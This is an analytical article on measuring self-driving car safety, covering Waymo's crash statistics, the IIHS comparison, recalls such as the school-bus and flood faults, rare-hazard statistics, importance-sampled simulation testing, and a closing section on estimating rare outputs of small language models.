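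Waymo's cars can no longer be reliably compared with human drivers on crashes that cause only minor damage. According to the company's release notes (Waymo, 2025), new federal rules that took effect on 16 June 2025 require a company to report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. No data on human drivers follow such a lopsided rule, so Waymo stopped publishing a comparison for all crashes. It had already called the human benchmark for that comparison the least trustworthy one available.

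The reductions also vary widely by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark, a reduction of 96 per cent. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of 48 per cent. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The figures do not show who was at fault.

Results for single cities need care too. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and about 15 per cent of the time they would have none by luck.

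### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

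The researchers started from the reports that all driverless-car companies had filed with NHTSA. They removed duplicates, events off public roads and cases in which the automation was not engaged. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each remaining crash. A crash counted automatically if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent passed this filter, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

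This step relies on judgement, though at least one likely bias makes the driverless cars look worse by comparison. Their sensors are expensive, so a light knock can do enough damage to count. Many human drivers also fail to report crashes that they should, to keep their insurance premiums from rising.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis found a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes, covers a longer period and uses a benchmark adjusted for location. The two findings are compatible because the percentage depends heavily on the outcome measured and the method used.

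The IIHS study is a check on Waymo's methods more than new evidence about its cars. It covers 50 million miles from the same driving record, using crash reports from the companies and mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other companies do not disclose their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. That seems fair. Together, the two analyses show that, on the surface streets where Waymo operated, its cars were in far fewer crashes that injured people than human drivers were.

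### Why deaths remain harder

Neither analysis settles whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes instead of publishing a separate count. That category contains about three crashes, so at most three of the crashes counted were fatal, and possibly none. There could also be deaths connected with the cars that are missing from this category, because the analysis leaves out crashes without contact and lists a case as "unknown" if Waymo could not get the police report in time.

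The table shows what each possible number would imply.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the upper limit would be just above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is only a rough standard here because it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it covers all American roads, including freeways.

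Deaths have plausibly fallen along with serious injuries, and if the reduction is large, it will take fewer than 11 billion miles to show it. A fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles would have about an 87 per cent chance of showing that its rate was lower within 580 million miles, roughly twice Waymo's current total. Until then, inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries assumes that deaths make up a similar share of serious crashes for human and automated drivers. That may be false, because a driving system might avoid the ordinary collisions that break bones but still, on rare occasions, fail to brake at all.

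### When the software changes

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Waymo pools the miles from every version of its software. Waymo's figures suggest that the rate has changed over time. In an earlier count, its cars had been in 34 crashes with an airbag deployment over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Over about 200 million miles since then, they have been in roughly 46 more, or 0.23 per million. Better software or a change in where the cars drive may explain the fall.

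Waymo defends pooling miles across versions by pointing out that splitting them would leave too few for each version. It also notes that researchers pool data on automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's service has affected safety so far, but it doesn't establish that next month's version will be safe. Waymo says it evaluates each release separately before deploying it.

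Zhao and colleagues projected the trend in Waymo's earlier testing by fitting several software reliability growth models to 51 months of data, during which human test drivers took over from the software 528 times. After correcting each model for its past forecasting errors, they estimated that the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider this method useful for planning tests but unsuitable for proving safety. The latest software update might have made serious failures much more common, and the forecasts would not change until one happened.

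A strict assessor would restart the count after every significant update. Salako and Muhammad apply their 2026 results only to the period between such updates, but they describe other methods that use evidence from before a change. These methods need an additional premise, usually some confidence that the new version is at least as good as the old one. For example, suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version had fewer than 0.029 serious crashes per million miles, and 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15 per cent (5 plus 10), so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the new version is also below 0.029.

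Conservative Bayesian inference can start from that 85 per cent. The new version then needs about 6.7 million miles without a serious crash to give 95 per cent confidence that it is below the human rate of 0.21. Without that starting point, it would need 14.3 million. The old miles therefore reduce the number of new miles needed, but only given the belief that the update did no harm. Support for that belief has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the new version or an argument that the change left the safety-critical parts alone. The school-bus violations after Waymo's update suggest that an update may not fix even the problem it was meant to fix.

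Companies can also limit the risk while they collect new evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues to release a system in stages. A few cars drive first, and each period of safe operation justifies driving somewhat more miles in the next.

Miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about how the new version handles rare cases than about its serious crashes overall. The assessor can be right that the new version has no more serious crashes overall even if it handles some kinds of scene worse, as long as it handles others better. Retraining can also change a network's answers to unusual inputs while barely changing its average accuracy, as D'Amour and colleagues found. If engineers retrain the network that detects vehicles, even a hundred overhanging loads that the old version handled correctly would be weak evidence about how the new version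 will handle the next one, unless the engineers replay recordings of those encounters through the new software.

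## How rare hazards are distributed, and what repairing them achieves

A fleet's failure rate alone does not show how much repairs will improve it, because that depends on how many different faults cause the failures. If a handful of faults cause most of them, engineers can repair each fault as they find it and soon have a much safer car. If nearly every failure has its own cause, repairing each one makes the car hardly any safer.

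A hazard here is a kind of situation in which the system fails. Imagine two worlds in which a fleet averages one failure every 100,000 miles, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per mile. In the ten-hazard world, each hazard causes a failure once per million miles (10⁻⁶). In the million-hazard world, each hazard causes a failure once per 100 billion miles (10⁻¹¹). Without repairs, both fleets average 100 failures over 10 million miles.

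In the ten-hazard world, each hazard appears about ten times in that distance, and the chance that a particular one has not yet appeared is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Repairing every hazard seen so far therefore removes practically all the risk. In the million-hazard world, the 100 failures almost certainly have 100 different causes. Repairing all 100 lowers the failure rate by 100 × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻⁹ per mile, which is 0.01 per cent of the total.

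The general formula is short. If hazard *i* causes failures at a rate of *r*ᵢ per mile, the chance that it has not appeared in *n* miles is e^(−*r*ᵢ*n*). If engineers perfectly repair every hazard that has appeared, the expected failure rate that remains is

*r*₁e^(−*r*₁*n*) + *r*₂e^(−*r*₂*n*) + *r*₃e^(−*r*₃*n*) + …

Real hazards presumably have a wide range of frequencies, so the table also includes a mixed world with 2 hazards at 10⁻⁶ per mile, 20 at 10⁻⁷, 200 at 10⁻⁸, 2,000 at 10⁻⁹ and 20,000 at 10⁻¹⁰. Each group contributes a fifth of the risk. The table shows how much of the original risk remains after perfect repairs.

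| Miles driven | Ten hazards | Mixed | A million hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.005% | 65% | 99.99% |
| 100 million | under 0.001% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | under 0.001% | 25% | 99% |
| 10 billion | under 0.001% | 7% | 90% |

In the mixed world, the first 10 million miles of driving remove about a third of the risk. After that, each tenfold increase in driving removes another fifth.

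### The heavy-tail argument

The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that real driving has a heavy tail, meaning that huge numbers of rare events, each probably missing from the training data, together carry too much risk to ignore. He compares this to studying a lottery from a sample of a million tickets, which probably contains no million-dollar prize, although the largest prizes are the main reason people play. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, and important.

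Many of these events are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination. Twenty yes/no features already give more than a million combinations, so a million hazards could arise this way.

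Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. This definition is useful because it depends on the system's training data rather than on what an observer finds unusual. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. But he adds that, barring broken equipment, any mistake by a self-driving car shows by definition that it met an edge case. That goes too far, because no failure could then count as evidence against the theory that edge cases cause failures.

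He also doesn't measure how heavy the tail is, which depends partly on how much each repair covers, and so on the software and its engineers as well as the roads. An overhanging turbine blade, a ladder on a van and a load of long timber are three hazards if each needs its own repair, but only one if a single change makes the car brake for all of them. Suppose the million hazards fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and one repair fixes a whole group. Each group then causes failures at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile, and repairing the failures seen in 10 million miles removes about 9.5 per cent of the risk, compared with 0.01 per cent if each hazard needs its own repair.

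### The curse of rarity

A hazard that appears in the data can still be hard to learn from. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the phrase to mean that when important events are very infrequent, most of the available data contain little information about them. They distinguish this from the "curse of dimensionality", Richard Bellman's term for the way data become sparse as the number of variables grows. Driving has both problems, since its many variables produce an enormous range of situations and only a tiny share of those are dangerous.

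Liu and Feng's main theorem concerns the training step that adjusts a network's parameters. Each example gives a small proposed change, and the training program averages these changes over many examples. Suppose that safety-critical examples make up a fraction ρ of the data and that the changes from ordinary examples average out to zero. The ordinary examples then give no information about which way to move the parameters, but they add noise because their individual changes are not zero. The theorem compares the plain average with one that counts the change from every ordinary example as zero. Both have the correct expected value, but the variance of the plain average is at least 1/ρ times as large, provided that ordinary and critical examples produce changes of the same average squared size.

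For example, suppose ρ is one in a million and every change has size 1. The critical changes all point the same way, while the ordinary ones point forwards or backwards at random, so the true average is one-millionth. With the plain average, the noise shrinks to that size only after a trillion examples. Counting ordinary examples as zero reduces this to a million examples, of which about one is critical.

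Liu and Feng note that the assumption of equal sizes is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still largely random. Once a network handles ordinary traffic well, ordinary examples would produce only small corrections, so less noise would obscure the critical examples. The remedy also requires engineers to know which examples are critical. Crash recordings are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses. Much of a crash recording may also be irrelevant if nothing dangerous happened until the last few seconds.

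The curse of rarity applies even to a single rare hazard, whereas the heavy tail is the problem of having many different ones. A company that collects 1,000 recordings of overhanging loads has largely solved the curse of rarity for that hazard, but all the other rare hazards remain.

### Estimating the share of unseen hazards

A company cannot list the hazards it has not met, but it can estimate how much of its risk they cause. The method, Good–Turing estimation, grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Engineers sort the failures so far into kinds and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once. Then

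chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ total failures.

If the failures are independent draws from one distribution, each failure in the record was equally likely to come last. The last one would have been new to the engineers only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record. The chance of that is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of failures, and the next failure has about the same chance of being new.

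In the ten-hazard world, nearly all 100 failures are repeats, so the estimate is close to zero, while in the million-hazard world it is close to 100 per cent. Two fleets with the same number of failures over the same distance can therefore get opposite forecasts of what repairs will achieve.

A less extreme fleet might have 200 failures in 20 million miles. Twelve kinds account for 150 of them, and five of those twelve have occurred exactly twice. The other 50 failures are each of a different kind, seen only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 50 ÷ 200, or 25 per cent. The overall rate is one failure per 100,000 miles, so unseen kinds cause about one per 400,000 miles. This risk would remain even after perfect repairs to all 62 known kinds.

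An extension of the method estimates the combined share of risk from the kinds seen once as twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by the total number of failures. Here that is 2 × 5 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent. Repairing the twelve recurring kinds would therefore remove about 70 per cent of the risk, while repairing the other 50 would remove only about 5 per cent. A programme that gave every kind equal attention would spend most of its effort on those 50.

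With 200 failures, chance alone can put the 25 per cent estimate wrong by about 7 percentage points in either direction. There are also several more basic limits:

- **Changing conditions.** The estimate applies to further driving of the same sort. It gives no guidance about a new city, where the uniformity assumption is again in doubt.
- **Classification.** If the engineers file all 200 failures under "did not stop", no kind has occurred only once and the estimate is zero. If they record the colour of every vehicle involved, nearly every kind is unique. The useful classification puts together the failures that one repair would fix, which the engineers may not know yet.
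- **Repairs.** If engineers repair each hazard after its first failure, no kind can recur, and the estimate is 100 per cent even in the ten-hazard world. To avoid this, they have to keep counting how often the repaired situations arise and whether the old software would have failed in them.
- **Clusters.** If seven cars drive into the same closed lane on one night, the failures are not independent, and seven entries in the log may be evidence of one unusual situation.
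- **Severity.** The method estimates how often new kinds will appear, but a new kind might be a scraped mirror or a death.

### What Waymo's recalls repaired

All the calculations above assume perfect repairs. The table lists six Waymo recalls, which give some evidence of how repairs turn out in practice. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which American law requires even if the company has already updated the software, and the cars usually stay in service.

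| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, finished in December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for school buses, then passed them | Software update, finished in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
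| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software update, finished in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had stopped traffic | Software update, finished in November 2026 |

The barrier crashes look like typical rare-case failures. NBC Washington reported in *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* that the software sometimes failed to detect thin or partly stationary objects, and that at least seven low-speed crashes followed between 2022 and 2024. Better detection is the obvious repair for such a fault, but most of the later cases were different.

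#### School buses

The school-bus fault came from an update released on 20 August 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing. So the software had detected the bus and begun the correct response, but a rule suited to ordinary city buses then overrode it.

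NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 because of a single media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned, correctly, that the fleet had very likely done the same thing elsewhere. Waymo later traced 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* that by 5 December the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passings that school year and Atlanta's public schools knew of six.

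NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the November 2025 repair, and a year later it opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to check whether the repair was adequate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. NHTSA has not found that the repair failed, and it is keeping the incident total confidential, as the blog Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without that total and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, outsiders cannot calculate how much the failure rate changed.

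The absence of citations is some evidence of improvement, since there had been 12 in about seven weeks of the previous autumn. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired. In the 12 January 2026 incident, which the NTSB is investigating, the car drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A school district would count this as the same failure as those of the previous autumn, but to an engineer it is a separate hazard. The November update could have worked as intended without preventing it.

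#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Engadget reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that the flood swept the car away. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for years.

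More training pictures of floodwater might not have helped, because the software had already detected the danger but then responded wrongly. Waymo did not explain why in its filing, but stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, and slowing down is a reasonable response to a large puddle. The right choice depends on the depth of the water, which is difficult to judge from its surface.

Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a final remedy. Shrinking the operating domain like this works only if the company knows where floods will occur. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

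#### Freeway construction zones

The freeway cases involved several faults. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, in which its cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed these events to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

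Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, after a software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, partly because the incidents had recurred after earlier corrective action. Waymo then filed another recall but did not yet have a final remedy.

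The June repair did not fully remove the problem, which came back within months. There were 13 reported events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. These counts don't show whether the rate per mile fell, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for these periods. The rate may have fallen considerably, since Waymo extended freeway service to Miami in May and Austin in September. The categories in the two filings also may not match exactly.

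#### Traffic officers and a power cut

The other recall of November 2026 followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. As AutoSpies recounts in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car recognised an officer and obeyed the signal to stop. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car did not treat the instruction as still valid once the officer was out of sight.

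During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and the blocked streets delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports these figures, but they may not be reliable, because its account of the January school-bus incident differs from the NTSB's. One dark traffic light is not very unusual, and a car waiting at it does little harm, but dozens of cars waiting at the same time can block a city's streets. A test of individual cars at dark traffic lights could therefore miss the hazard.

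In January 2026 a Waymo car also struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. It is too early to class this as a software failure.

### Rare failures and a good average

These cases are compatible with Waymo's low rate of serious crashes on surface streets. Most of them injured nobody, so they don't add to the injury count, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. A fault can also be dangerous but too rare to change the average.

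The school-bus fault, for example, led to twelve citations in about 14 million miles, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 such passings would seriously injure a child, the fault would cause one serious crash in about 1.2 billion miles. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash of any kind per 90 million miles, so the fault would raise their rate by less than a tenth, and a record of 271 million miles would probably contain no serious crash caused by it.

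Koopman objects to treating such events as harmless just because nobody was hurt, saying that "getting lucky doesn't scale". He is right that a near miss is evidence of danger, but the injury record is evidence too, because it puts a bound on the total harm from all the hazards together. A regulator may still reasonably act against a fault that barely affects that total, especially when the people at risk are children or road workers and the company can repair the fault.

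As a fleet grows, reports of strange failures will become more frequent even if the cars are getting safer. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles would appear about once a year in a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, and about every five weeks in a fleet ten times as large. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

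### Repairs that cover more than one hazard

If every repair fixed only the hazard that prompted it, no company could keep up with a heavy tail of rare hazards. Some of Waymo's repairs are broader. One part of the June 2026 update makes a car slow down when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone, which should reduce the danger in layouts that no engineer has seen. But broad rules can be wrong in particular cases. The car in the flood slowed down, which is generally cautious, but it needed to stop. The school-bus fault arose because the software applied a broad rule about keeping out of the way of buses where it should not have.

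Updates can also create hazards. In the million-hazard world, 100 perfect repairs lower the failure rate by 10⁻⁹ per mile. If one of those updates introduces a fault that causes a failure once in a billion miles, it cancels the benefit of all 100. The August 2025 update introduced a fault roughly a thousand times more frequent than that, going by the citations alone. Engineers found it within weeks because it was so frequent, whereas a fault that appears once in a billion miles could remain in the software for years.

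Koopman adds that retraining may fail to correct a behaviour. He cites a *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. He suspects end-to-end learning (the single-network design) is the cause, but calls this speculation. Waymo's explanation of the autumn 2025 cases is more specific and does not depend on end-to-end learning.

Koopman thinks companies will need remote human assistants for a long time to handle hazards that nobody has repaired. This can work only if the car recognises that it needs help, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the assistant seldom makes mistakes. He considers the first condition a major technical challenge because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In the January school-bus case, the car did recognise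 that it needed help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. A widespread power cut makes the third condition harder to meet because many cars may need help at once, so Koopman urges companies to have enough staff ready for such a surge.

He also wants companies to look for hazards before they cause an incident. He compares this to early aviation, where engineers could learn a great deal by fixing problems as they saw them. Flying would never have become as safe as it is now, he says, if they had waited for crashes before making repairs.

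## Evidence about rare cases that does not wait for them to happen

To follow Koopman's advice and look for hazards before they cause an incident, engineers need evidence about rare failures that nobody has seen yet. A driving record samples rare failures directly, but only over hundreds of millions of miles. Engineers can also make rare cases common in a simulator, extrapolate from milder events, have the car recognise unfamiliar situations, or argue from the car's design. These methods depend less on past mileage, but each relies on its own assumption about cases nobody has observed.

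### Making rare events common

Suppose one in 100,000 of the stopped vehicles a car meets has an overhanging load, and the car fails on one in ten of those. The probability of such a failure is then one in a million (10⁻⁶) per encounter with a stopped vehicle. The chance variation in a count of failures is roughly the square root of the count, so engineers need about 100 failures to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10 per cent. If they simulate ordinary traffic, that takes about 100 million encounters.

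Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer simulated encounters by changing the mix of traffic and correcting for the difference. If the engineers put an overhanging load in one encounter in ten, the car fails once in 100 encounters, so 10,000 encounters produce the 100 failures. Overhanging loads are now 10,000 times as common as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶, as before.

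In general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability of encounter *x* on the road and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. After *n* simulated encounters,

estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*) over all the failures.

This is correct on average as long as every failure that could happen on the road has some chance of happening in the test.

The engineers have to supply *P*, and any error in it carries over to their estimate. Suppose overhanging loads actually make up one in 10,000 stopped vehicles, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. The simulation runs as before, and the engineers count 100 failures and report a probability of 10⁻⁶, give or take 10 per cent, which is too low by a factor of ten. More simulation would reduce the 10 per cent margin but would not correct the factor-of-ten error.

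Still, *P* is easier to measure than a failure rate. Ten million recorded encounters would contain about 100 overhanging loads, enough to estimate their frequency to within 10 per cent even if the car handled every one correctly. That frequency doesn't depend on the software, so after an update engineers can reuse it and test the new version in the simulator, without assuming that it behaves like the old one. They still have to assume that their traffic frequencies are right and that the software would respond to a real scene as it does to the simulated one.

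Importance sampling gets harder as the number of variables grows. A test that alters the behaviour of ten vehicles at 100 moments each multiplies 1,000 ratios together. If each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the average squared product is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so the test needs about 21,000 times as many runs as one that weights every run equally. According to Liu and Feng, this exponential growth is why most earlier uses of importance sampling in driving kept to simple scenarios.

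### An accelerated driving test

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, limited the number of altered ratios. In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles follow a statistical model of human driving. A neural network picks occasional moments when the most dangerous of these vehicles may make a hostile move, such as cutting in, and sets the probability that it does. All other moves keep their natural probabilities.

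The researchers trained this network despite the curse of rarity by discarding the moments that involved no danger. In a preliminary exercise, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network learned the task from the remaining steps, while an identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30 per cent. The first three rows come from simulations. In the last two, a real car running open-source driving software drove on a test track among simulated vehicles.

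| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The ordinary figures for the tracks must have been calculated, since nobody could run 25 million tests with one car. But for the 400-metre highway, the researchers ran 234 million ordinary simulations as a check. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the accelerated simulations. After reweighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from the ordinary simulations within the precision of the test, which is strong evidence that the reweighting works.

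The experiment doesn't show that the simulated traffic is realistic. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match the ordinary simulation on average. They argue separately that the ordinary simulation represents the real world because its traffic model comes from recorded driving. That argument relies on the uniformity assumption, which the experiment doesn't test. They also mention a scheme that divides the driving environment into six layers, and say that they mainly varied two, the moving objects and the shape of the road. Floods and temporary lane closures, which led to Waymo recalls, belong to other layers. The simulation also describes vehicles only by position and speed, so it can't represent one with a turbine blade sticking out of the back.

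A network that searches for failures can also miss some. In one variant of the training, the network provoked more and more crashes, but the test it produced underestimated the crash rate. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) describes a general tendency for learned searches to keep returning to failures they have already found. Suppose two kinds of failure contribute equally to the risk, but under the test one occurs about once in 100 runs and the other about once in a million. In 10,000 runs, the second has a 99 per cent chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the engineers will report about half the true risk, with a narrow margin of error.

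### Simulation fidelity

The ratio *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*) corrects for how often a scene occurs but not for mistakes in the scene itself. If a car fails on one in ten simulated overhanging loads but half of the real ones, the estimate is five times too low, even with exact frequencies. Engineers can look for such errors by staging some of the scenes on a track. If the simulator predicts 10 failures in 100 staged encounters and the car fails 50 times, the simulator is wrong. If the counts agree, the engineers must still assume that the simulator is as realistic for the scenes they didn't stage.

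Some newer simulators use neural networks, trained on recordings, to generate what the car's sensors would register. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve released in 2025, generates video from several cameras at once. In February 2026, Waymo announced a similar system that also generates lidar data. These systems make it much easier to produce unusual scenes, including ones that no fleet has recorded.

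But the generator is a learned system too, and its own training data may contain no turbine blades. It might draw a convincing blade but give it the dense lidar reflections of a lorry's side. The simulated car would then stop because of reflections that a real blade would not produce. Engineers can measure realism most easily in ordinary traffic, where they have plenty of recordings for comparison. A high average score for realism therefore doesn't show that rare scenes are realistic, just as a high average score for driving doesn't show that the car handles them well.

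A simulator's fidelity matters less if the aim is only to find failures. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing, in which a car is judged by how it handles representative and dangerous situations instead of by its total mileage. If a simulated crash also happens when engineers stage the scene on a track, they have found a real hazard, however crude the simulator was. If the car never crashes in the simulator, the result is much harder to interpret.

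### Extrapolating from milder events

Near misses are more common than crashes, and their frequency may indicate how often crashes will happen. Suppose that over a million miles, a fleet's cars pass within 2 metres of an obstacle at speed 1,000 times, within 1.5 metres 100 times and within 1 metre 10 times. Each half-metre closer reduces the count by a factor of ten. If the pattern continues, the cars will pass within half a metre once per million miles and hit something once per 10 million miles.

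Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives some support to estimating the probability of rare events from less extreme ones. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Engineers can fit one of these shapes to their most extreme observations and use it to estimate the probability of worse ones. They can estimate the probability of a crash from near misses alone, but they have to assume that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses.

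That assumption fails when crashes have a different cause. A car that detects an obstacle but misestimates its distance will have many near misses for every crash, whereas a car that doesn't detect the turbine blade will drive into it without a series of near misses first. Suppose undetected objects cause one crash per 2 million miles. There is a 61 per cent chance that the first million miles contain none of these crashes, so the engineers' curve may fit perfectly even though the true crash rate is 0.6 per million miles, six times the forecast of 0.1.

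Even with a single cause, the data may not reach far enough into the tail for the standard shape to apply. Engineers can restrict themselves to the most extreme events, but that leaves them with very few.

### Forecasts of rare language-model outputs

Such forecasts are hard to check for cars, because checking them means waiting for crashes. They are easier to check for small language models, which researchers can run billions of times. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this with three small models. They fed each one random text from eight sources, such as fragments of computer code, and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

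Their simplest method was direct extrapolation. A model gives every possible token a score and outputs the one with the highest. The researchers measured how far the target token's score fell short of the highest, fitted a bell curve to these shortfalls, and used the curve to estimate the chance that the shortfall would drop to zero. This barely beat guessing the same probability for every token. A bell curve can fit most of the data well and still give a badly wrong estimate for a one-in-a-million case.

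A better method split the model's internal state into two parts and paired each first part with every second part in the sample, so 65,536 runs produced about 4.3 billion artificial states. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the researchers had only made sure that they were uncorrelated. Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the model produce the target token, did best overall.

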